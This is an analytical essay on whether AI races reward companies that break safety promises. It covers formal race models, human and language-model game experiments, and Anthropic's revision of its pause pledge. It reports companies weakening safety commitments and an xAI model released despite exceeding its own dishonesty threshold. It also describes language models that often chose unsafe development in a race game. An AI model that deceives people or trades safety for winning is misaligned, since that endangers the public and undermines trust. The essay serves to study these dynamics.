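# Whether AI Development Races Reward the Actors Least Bound by Their Promises

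## The claim, the counterclaim and the kinds of promise at issue

An AI race is a competition in which the participants believe that building advanced AI first will bring a much larger reward than building it second. Most participants are companies, and a handful of these, the frontier companies, train models that are among the most capable at the time. Many have made commitments, which are public promises that limit what they may later do, whether or not anyone can enforce them. Some promised to stop training if they could not make a model safe. Others promised to keep their models out of autonomous weapons, or to spread the wealth that advanced AI might bring. People who study the race disagree about whether keeping such promises makes a company more or less likely to win. The answer matters a good deal for promises to share wealth, because if breaking promises helps companies win, the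 company with the most wealth to share will tend to be one that does not keep its promises.

Five American companies make up much of the field. Anthropic, which started in 2021, makes the Claude models. Its annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, and it planned to list its shares on November 19 at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, according to Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* reported that Gemini had 1 billion users and ChatGPT had a similar number of weekly users. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was seeking up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and ties it closely to his social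 network, X. The best-known competitors elsewhere include DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France.

The AI race has no agreed finish line. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observed in October that none of the four developers had said what winning would mean, and that a lead on a benchmark differs from a lead in revenue or users. Whether one company is "ahead" therefore depends on the measure.

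### Two arguments about who wins

The argument that a race favours promise-breakers runs in four steps:

1. Keeping a promise costs speed. A company that tests a model for longer, refuses a contract or halts a training run loses time or money, and a rival may gain by it.
2. Speed decides the race.
3. Actors differ in how ready they are to break promises.
4. The winners will therefore include a larger share of promise-breakers than the starting field did.

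*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes, "Those prepared to throw safety out the window may get to ASI first." ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) had already described the mechanism. It considers several companies working on a similar system, each of which prefers first place to second and second to third. A company that spends less on responsible development raises its own expected rank and lowers everyone else's. Because all the companies have this incentive, all may cut that spending, possibly until winning is barely worthwhile.

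The conclusion is about proportions, so one scrupulous winner would not refute it. But the argument needs every premise. A promise that delays a company by a week hardly matters if the winner leads by a year. And if every company would break its word under the same pressure, there are no differences in character for the race to reward.

The counterclaim has the same shape:

1. Outsiders can tell, at least roughly, which actors keep their promises.
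2. Researchers, investors, customers and governments give more to the actors they trust.
3. Those resources decide the race.
4. The winners will therefore include a larger share of promise-keepers than the starting field did.

It is easy to show that resources matter. Anthropic warned investors that without enough compute (processing power), it might be unable to train competitive models. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly eleven years of revenue at its October rate, so the company depends heavily on outsiders to lend, invest and buy. It is much harder to show that trust drives their decisions, since an investor may care only about growth.

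A lead can also create trust. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists a better reputation, along with data, hardware and talent, among the benefits of coming first. A leader would then look trusted and well staffed even if trust had not helped it get ahead. Evidence for the counterclaim therefore has to show that the trust came before the lead.

Both arguments can be right about the same company. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports two disclosures that Anthropic made to investors. The company said it had limited the release of Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and had potentially given up near-term revenue by doing so. It also warned that employees who joined for the safety mission could lose trust in management if they thought the company was falling short. Some of them might then leave. The effect on the race depends on whether a company loses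 more in speed, money or opportunities by keeping a commitment than it gains in staff, capital, customers or state support because others believe it.

Rivals' reactions complicate this calculation. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which speed and safety draw on the same resources. In the model, a company that can convincingly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. Rivals have reason to do so only if the commitment is credible, meaning they expect the company to keep it because breaking it would harm the company or be impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can also keep competition from eroding safety.

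### Selection, erosion and entry

Suppose that three of the four leading companies have promised to pause if their models become too dangerous, and that a year later only one of the four leaders has such a promise. Three quite different histories could produce that headline:

- **Selection.** Two companies kept their pledges and fell behind, and two established rivals without pledges took their places.
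- **Erosion.** The same four companies still lead, and two of them dropped their pledges because competition had made them expensive.
- **Entry.** Two newcomers that never made a pledge overtook two companies that had.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that where safety slows growth, the trade-off works as "a selection effect which favours the least morally conscientious actors". It treats erosion, in which conscientious actors lower their own standards to keep up, as a further danger. The strict form of the claim is about selection, but much of the evidence people cite for it shows erosion.

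The clearest recent case of promises apparently eroding comes from the July 2026 safety index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still came first, with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta came fourth, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute's views may well have influenced the grades, but the pattern is what one would expect if leading companies gave up promises to keep their lead.

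Laboratory evidence also shows that people's conduct can change with their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and fixed attitudes to risk alone could not explain their decisions. But a game between individuals differs greatly from a company with a board and a payroll, so the finding is more useful for illustrating how promises can erode than for measuring how much they do.

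Entry is easy to overlook because it involves no broken promise. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the same safety commitments. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* lists the companies, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among them. If either took the lead, it would not have broken the commitments those 16 companies made.

Distinguishing selection, erosion and entry requires dated records of what each company had promised and where it ranked. Under selection, strict companies lose rank while their pledges remain in force and unchanged. Under erosion, companies change their promises, typically after falling behind or seeing a rival close in. Under entry, new companies with no earlier promises to compare reach the top. Selection and erosion are hard to separate when some companies drop their pledges and survive while others refuse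 and decline, because the survivors have then been selected for their willingness to drop pledges. The most informative evidence would be what happened to the position of a company that kept a demanding promise when its rivals did not, but with so few frontier companies, such cases will be rare.

The difference affects how the winner is likely to behave after the race. A winner that won through selection was always more willing than its rivals to break promises, and there is no reason to expect winning to change that. If the winner instead gave up promises under pressure, it might keep the remaining ones once the pressure lifts, or it might go on breaking them out of habit.

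### Four kinds of promise, and when each one costs

A **pause pledge** is a promise to stop or delay training or release if safeguards are inadequate. The Seoul signatories promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. They also promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that particular capabilities trigger. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer gives up little under a pause pledge until a model nears a threshold, when it may suddenly have to stop or delay work in the middle of the race. That prospect puts pressure on the developer's judgement of the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe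 the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* on why Anthropic dropped the binding version of its policy in February 2026.

A **use restriction** forbids certain uses of a model, and it hurts the developer whenever a large customer wants one of them. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human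 extinction*. The restriction brought Anthropic both losses and gains. Hours after the Pentagon cut its use of Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, but within days Claude had risen to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

**Governance charters** set out who controls a company and for what purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its 2021 documents gave that purpose as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). It is hard to say what conduct would clearly violate either wording. A charter costs a company money when profit and purpose conflict, for instance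 when directors reject a lucrative deal on safety grounds. It can also make other promises more or less credible. Anthropic's seven founders will keep just over half of the shareholder votes after the listing, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them, whether to make them break a promise or keep one.

A **benefit-sharing promise** commits its maker to pass on part of the wealth or power gained from advanced AI. The main sacrifice comes after the race is won. Until then there is little to hand over, so even an actor who intends to keep everything can easily make the promise and has little reason to repudiate it. Having kept the promise so far is therefore weak evidence about what the actor will do later. The promise can still be a disadvantage during the race if the actor needs investors, because they are paying for future profits, and a binding promise to give some of those away ought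 to lower the share price today. OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' returns when it restructured in 2025, well before anyone had won.

### Breaking, revising and never promising

A company breaks a promise when it acts against a commitment it has not withdrawn. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI defended the release by saying that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding.

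A company revises a promise openly when it changes the words in public, under a clause that allowed for changes, before it acts on the new version. Breach and open revision may save the same amount of time, but revision should damage trust less, since anyone who had read the clause knew that the promise could change. For the same reason, a promise that its maker can rewrite at will deserved less trust to begin with. Under Anthropic's revised policy, the company will delay development only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it can keep this promise to the letter and still not pause in a close race.

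Many real disputes fall between breach and revision. OpenAI classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable in cybersecurity. On a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, that classification required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two outside critics, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher notes that no independent body existed to settle the matter before release. Without one, a company can often describe a breach as an interpretation.

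A count of broken promises is a poor guide to character because it penalises the companies that promised most, while a company that never promised has nothing to break or revise. A company may have respectable reasons to promise little. It may doubt that it can predict what safety will require, or expect that competition would force it to break its word. Mistral responded to its failing grade by arguing that it publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so customers can build the safety controls they need and outsiders can scrutinise the model. A reader could think this a bad answer on safety and still consider it honest.

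A long list of promises does not show good intentions either. If trust brings staff, money and customers, then an actor with no scruples has a strong reason to sound trustworthy, so the counterclaim itself implies that there will be insincere promises. Support for common rules can also be self-interested. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues point out that a company may want them because they reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an internal oversight team, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, its commitments did not appear to go much further than what frontier companies had already promised. Both Anthropic, which ranked first in the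 July index, and xAI, which received a failing grade, signed it, so a signature is very weak evidence of which of them would keep a promise that went against its interests.

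## How keeping a promise affects the odds of winning

How much a delay lowers a company's chance of coming first depends on how closely matched the competitors are. Researchers have built several mathematical models of AI races and run simplified races as experiments. This work shows which conditions each argument depends on, though it does not measure real companies.

### A race between equally scrupulous teams

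In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out a model that much later work builds on. Several teams, n in total, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

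Winning with an AI that works is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score, enough to close half of the largest possible capability gap when μ is 2, but only a tenth of it when μ is 10.

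Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful because a cut still raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, while each team is less likely to be the one whose AI causes a disaster.

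The results change when teams know more. These are the probabilities of disaster that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give at maximum enmity (e = 1):

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

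A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When μ is high, extra teams make it more likely that the winner is strong and therefore careful, so the risk falls from 1.3% to 0.5%. When every capability is public, the leader's safety level is limited by its lead over the second team. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 permits a safety level of 0.3. Extra teams tend to shrink that lead, which raises the risk. In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any capability, including its own, although at low enmity and low μ it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

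The most capable team wins in all three versions of the model, so the model does not prove that reckless teams win. Because the teams share the same values and face the same incentives, they all give up safety, and none improves its position by doing so.

### When only some teams keep a promise

This illustration isolates selection by keeping the model's rule for who wins and fixing the safety levels. Suppose that one of two teams has made a promise that lowers its score by d, while its rival has made none. The bound team then wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than d, which has probability (μ − d)²/(2μ²). This is because, when the two capabilities are plotted as a point in a square with sides of length μ, the points at which the bound team wins form a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are each μ − d.

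The table uses d = 0.5 and adds two races between five teams.

| Race | Chance at μ = 2 | Chance at μ = 10 | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bound team beats one unbound team | 28% | 45% | 50% |
| One unbound team beats four bound teams | 45% | 25% | 20% |
| One bound team beats four unbound teams | 5% | 15% | 20% |

The same promise handicaps a team much more in a close race than in one where capability varies a lot. The handicap also depends on how many other teams keep the promise. When μ is 2, a single promise-breaker among five teams more than doubles its chance of winning, though the four promise-keepers together still win 55% of the time. A single promise-keeper among four promise-breakers has only a 5% chance.

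Suppose, as the counterclaim holds, that the promise also earns the bound team a return to trust, meaning extra support that adds b to its score. Its handicap is then d − b. With two teams, μ = 2 and d = 0.5, the bound team wins about 40% of the time if b is 0.3, half the time if b is 0.5, and about 60% of the time if b is 0.7. The promise becomes an advantage once b exceeds d. This example cannot show how large b and d are for a real company.

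It also treats the race as a single draw. Frontier companies release many generations of models, and over several generations luck tends to even out while a steady disadvantage adds up. If each of ten generations brought a fresh draw of capability, and the highest total score won, the bound team's chance of winning at μ = 10 would fall from 45% to about 35%. Any gain from being trusted would accumulate in the same way. So a small but lasting difference between b and d could matter more over many releases than in a single one.

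A team can also win the race and have nothing to share, because its AI may cause a disaster. Suppose the bound team takes complete precautions (s = 1) and the unbound team takes half (s = 0.5), the same gap of 0.5 used above. The unbound team then causes a disaster in half of the races it wins. Of the races that end with a working AI, the bound team wins 44% at μ = 2 and 62% at μ = 10. Disasters thus reduce the share of successful winners that broke their promises. This effect applies only to promises about safety, since an actor that means to break a benefit-sharing promise may still take complete precautions.

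### How a commitment can slow rivals

The analysis so far has assumed that the rival does not react to the promise. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that react to each other as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In this model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes into speed and the eventual AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

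The model has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. Above that number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. In an article by the authors' school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, treating the decision to invest as an option that a firm can use now or later. It uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which firms rush towards an expected loss.

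This result makes a unilateral promise to stop look especially unattractive, because a firm that leaves the race gives up its chance of the prize and can still be harmed by everyone else's mistakes.

A promise to go more slowly can work better, because rivals who believe it slow down too. They probably do so because a firm facing a slower rival loses less by moving some resources from speed to safety. Every participant can end up better off, according to UChicago Harris.

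A team can become better off without becoming more likely to come first. In the two-team illustration, suppose that μ is 2 and both teams begin with a safety level of 0.5. Each has a 50% chance of coming first, but only a 25% chance of coming first with an AI that works. One team now commits to complete safety, and the other responds by raising its level to 0.8. The committed team comes first less often, about 40% of the time, but its AI always works, so its chance of a successful win rises from 25% to about 40%. The less careful rival gains more, with its chance of a successful win rising from 25% to about 48%.

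A promise-keeper might gladly accept that bargain. Someone who cares which kind of actor ends up in control has more reason to hesitate, since the committed team has an equal chance of winning only if the rival fully matches its caution. Whether the slowdowns of 2026 fit the pattern depends on when and why they happened, which the model cannot establish.

Other policies in the model also work through rivals' reactions. A cautious public project could make private firms more careful, much as a committed company could. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety where there are few competitors, because developers can spend more on safety as well as capability. This mildly supports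 the counterclaim, because if trust brings in capital, a company in a concentrated market need not spend all of it on speed.

An earlier model by one of the three authors, Polborn (2025), gives opposite results on several of these points. In it, all players settle on the same level of activity even if some value the prize more than others, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are stable. A promise from anyone else would therefore seem to achieve little. Adding players makes the outcome less reckless. Competition can be dangerous in both models, but they differ on whether more competitors make it worse, so advice to merge companies or limit their number depends on details that nobody can yet check against a real AGI race.

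### Promises that bind only if the rival agrees

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study a population of developers who race in pairs. Safe development costs money and is slower than unsafe development, which is free. The winner takes a large prize but loses it if its risk-taking leads to a disaster. Developers then tend to copy whoever earned more, so profitable behaviour spreads.

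Let k be how many times faster unsafe development is. In a short race, where the prize matters much more than earnings along the way, the outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two thresholds:

- Below 1 − 1/k, unsafe development is better for the group, and it spreads.
- Between 1 − 1/k and 1 − 1/(3k), safe development is better for the group, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
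- Above 1 − 1/(3k), safe development is better for the group, and it spreads.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, private and common interests conflict when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Intervention is needed only in that range. Punishing every unsafe developer would help there, but it would also suppress useful risk-taking where the danger is low, and a regulator may not know the true risk in advance.

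In a model by Han and colleagues, developers can make a pact before the race begins to act safely. It takes effect only if both sides accept. A developer that accepts and then develops unsafely faces a sanction that reduces its speed. The sanction can come from its partner, which gives up some speed to impose it, or from an outside institution. Developers that openly decline the pact can take risks without punishment.

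The population contains several types of developer. Some join the pact and keep it, but develop unsafely when racing anyone who refuses to join. Some of these also punish cheats, while others leave that burden to someone else. Other developers never join but always act safely, join and cheat, or decline to join and take risks openly. With sanctions in place, voluntary commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every kind of short race that Han and colleagues considered. Where private and common interests conflict, commitments backed by sanctions produced more safe development than punishment alone.

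The pact lets safe developers see which rivals have refused to join, so they can avoid giving those rivals an easy win. Its sanction also slows down developers who join and then cheat, which removes the reason to cheat. Without the sanction, cheats could use the pact to find partners who had agreed to go slowly.

A company's own pause pledge or use restriction differs from this kind of pact. A company that promises to be safe whatever its rivals do resembles the developer who never joins the pact and always acts safely, and it gets neither of the pact's benefits. The model therefore supports enforced, conditional promises and gives little support to unilateral ones. It is also unclear who would enforce such a pact between frontier companies. A company normally cannot slow down a rival that breaks the pact, but a government could if it noticed the breach in time.

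The model most naturally describes erosion, because its developers change their behaviour by imitating others. The same mathematics would fit a market in which unsuccessful companies disappear and new ones copy the survivors, which would be closer to selection.

### What people and language models do in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had paid volunteers play a version of this race as a game. Each participant ran a company and faced one competitor. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, they earned 1 point each that round, and if both chose unsafe development, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and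 the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further received 100 points, and players who tied received 50 each.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The experiment was completed by 340 people.

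In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models. The table compares the shares of unsafe choices. The human figures leave out the opening round.

| Maximum risk | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.4 nano | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3% | 57.7% | 64.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
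| 60% | 15.1% | 49.6% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 80.1% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 56.7% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 69.9% |

Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but people were no more careful at 90%. They were somewhat less careful at 10%, but the researchers added that condition later, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The game's design may partly explain the weak response. Over nine rounds against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it adds only a 10% risk of losing that prize.

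The opponent's previous choice mattered more. In one of the statistical models, the odds that a participant chose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The analysis was exploratory and does not establish cause, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

The experiment cannot test whether races select for recklessness, because its rules guarantee that the player who takes more risks finishes ahead. Both players complete the same number of rounds, and only unsafe choices bring extra steps. Pham and colleagues found that human winners chose unsafe development 16 percentage points more often than losers, but that gap follows from the rules and is not evidence about companies. Participants also could not make promises, attract investors or lose staff.

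The evidence is better on whether players differ in character, which selection requires. People who began with an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later, though the link weakened when the analysis accounted for how the race had developed. When Pham and colleagues sorted the human players by their behaviour, 39% fell into a group that tended to start cautiously and 50% into one that tended to start aggressively and respond to the opponent. The groups overlapped a good deal. Stable differences between people probably exist, but they are modest, and players also react strongly to the race itself.

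The language models varied more from one another, even though they faced the same incentives. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. Opus almost always took the unsafe option when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers told models to play executives with different appetites for risk, the share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious.

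These results are a poor basis for predicting what an AI adviser would recommend to a company. Pham and colleagues tested in detail whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The rate of unsafe development also showed no steady trend as the number of players increased. GPT-5 nano chose unsafe development in 16% of decisions with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of competition, and it does not resolve the disagreement between the formal models.

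### One winner, costly safety and visible promises

Most of these models give nearly all the reward to whoever finishes first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* limits its conclusions to races with a large prize for the winner and little for later arrivals. If second place is also worth having, keeping a promise is less of a disadvantage. With μ = 2 and d = 0.5, the lone bound team against four unbound ones has a 5% chance of finishing first, a quarter of an equal share. It has a 17% chance of finishing in the first two, which is less than half the equal share of 40%. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that would still do well if it lost also has less enmity towards the winner and less reason to cut corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study a promise to share extreme profits.

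Precautions may not always slow a company down, although that same paper assumes they do, as Armstrong and colleagues did. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the original model, a reader objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make AI effective in the real world. An AI that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product. For this kind of safety work, d could be close to zero or even negative. The objection is much weaker for a pause pledge, which matters only when a company would otherwise have gone ahead, and it does not apply to a use restriction that turns away a paying customer.

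The law could also change how much keeping a promise disadvantages a team. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed liability for private firms deters unsafe deployment, even where the possible harm includes extinction. In the illustration, a penalty that lowered the unbound team's score would reduce the promise-keeper's disadvantage, just as a benefit from being trusted would.

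The models also differ in what the players know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing each other's capabilities increases the danger, because a close rival frightens the leader into skimping on safety. Knowing each other's commitments can reduce the danger, and both the slowing of rivals and the pact depend on this knowledge. Companies may therefore do well to disclose their precautions while saying little about their progress. This is difficult in practice, because an outsider who checks whether a company has paused training will also learn something about how far the training had got.

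The return to trust, b, depends especially on what outsiders can see. If a rival makes the same promise and secretly ignores it, both companies receive b, but only the honest one bears d. The honest company's handicap is then the full d, however large b is, and at μ = 2 and d = 0.5 its chance of winning falls back to 28%. Trust therefore helps it only against rivals that outsiders don't believe. Now suppose that b is also 0.5 and that outsiders have an even chance of catching the liar early enough to withdraw their support. The honest company's chance rises to 39%. A reputation for lying might hurt the rival later, if it still needs anyone's trust after the race.

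## Safety pledges that AI companies weakened, and slowdowns they accepted

The formal models suggest that a safety promise is hardest to keep when rivals are close and have made no similar promise. Frontier companies have been in roughly that position for some time. The leaders loosened the pledges that might have forced them to stop, but in 2026 two of them slowed down, mostly without a pledge that required it.

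### How Anthropic changed its pause pledge

With the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) made "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that it expected to evolve. In a separate statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company singled out its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures required for those models.

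The procedures were grouped into AI Safety Levels. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a model at level 2 might give some help with biological weapons, but unreliably or in no more detail than a web search. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge, so it needed much stronger safeguards. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set tests for deployment that did not depend on what rivals were doing. The company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the level 3 thresholds. Otherwise, it first had to put the level 3 safeguards in place and check that the model did not need stronger ones.

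Anthropic replaced this arrangement on February 24, 2026. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated the measures it plans to take whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. An appendix covers what it will do in relation to competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
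|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk | Precautions at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
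| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working definition covers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

In a close race, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment in the second row of the table, so the appendix does not promise a delay in that case. The leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

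The new promise is conditional, like the pacts in Han and colleagues' model. But no rival has agreed to anything in return, nobody can impose sanctions, and Anthropic judges whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Second, the US government was more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, so rivals were less likely to face the same requirements. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to implement alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considered its own highest security standard "currently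 not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. The old pledge had not been much of a burden, since the company had introduced the level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. This looks like erosion, but Anthropic gave up the pledge because of a burden it expected to face later.

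Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported the change as a response to competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told *Time* that it was more about safety. He said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". These explanations overlap, because even if Kaplan sincerely had safety in mind, his reason for dropping the pledge was that rivals would not stop. Duffy and Eadicicco also noted that the announcement came in the same week as a Pentagon ultimatum over Anthropic's use restrictions, though they found no clear connection.

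The change can be read as a broken promise or a revised one. An Anthropic insider who took significant responsibility for it defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to amend the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the insider conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post cited an earlier article that promised delay "if needed", and thought it would be strange if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, describe the old policy simply as a commitment to pause if the required safeguards were not ready.

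On balance, Anthropic revised the text openly. It had reserved the right to make changes, and it published and explained the new version before relying on it. But people who had trusted Anthropic because of the pause pledge could reasonably complain, since few readers would have guessed how much depended on the warning about other developers.

Some earlier changes were much smaller. Anthropic's log of its policy's versions (2026) records that a 2024 review found several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated the level 3 safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.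 Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users, not from the few employees able to steal a model. Both changes are defensible, but each made the company's own rule easier to satisfy without requiring any outsider's agreement.

The same is true of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also has a role in Anthropic's governance. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. It kept the appendix about competitors in version 3.4, issued in July 2026.

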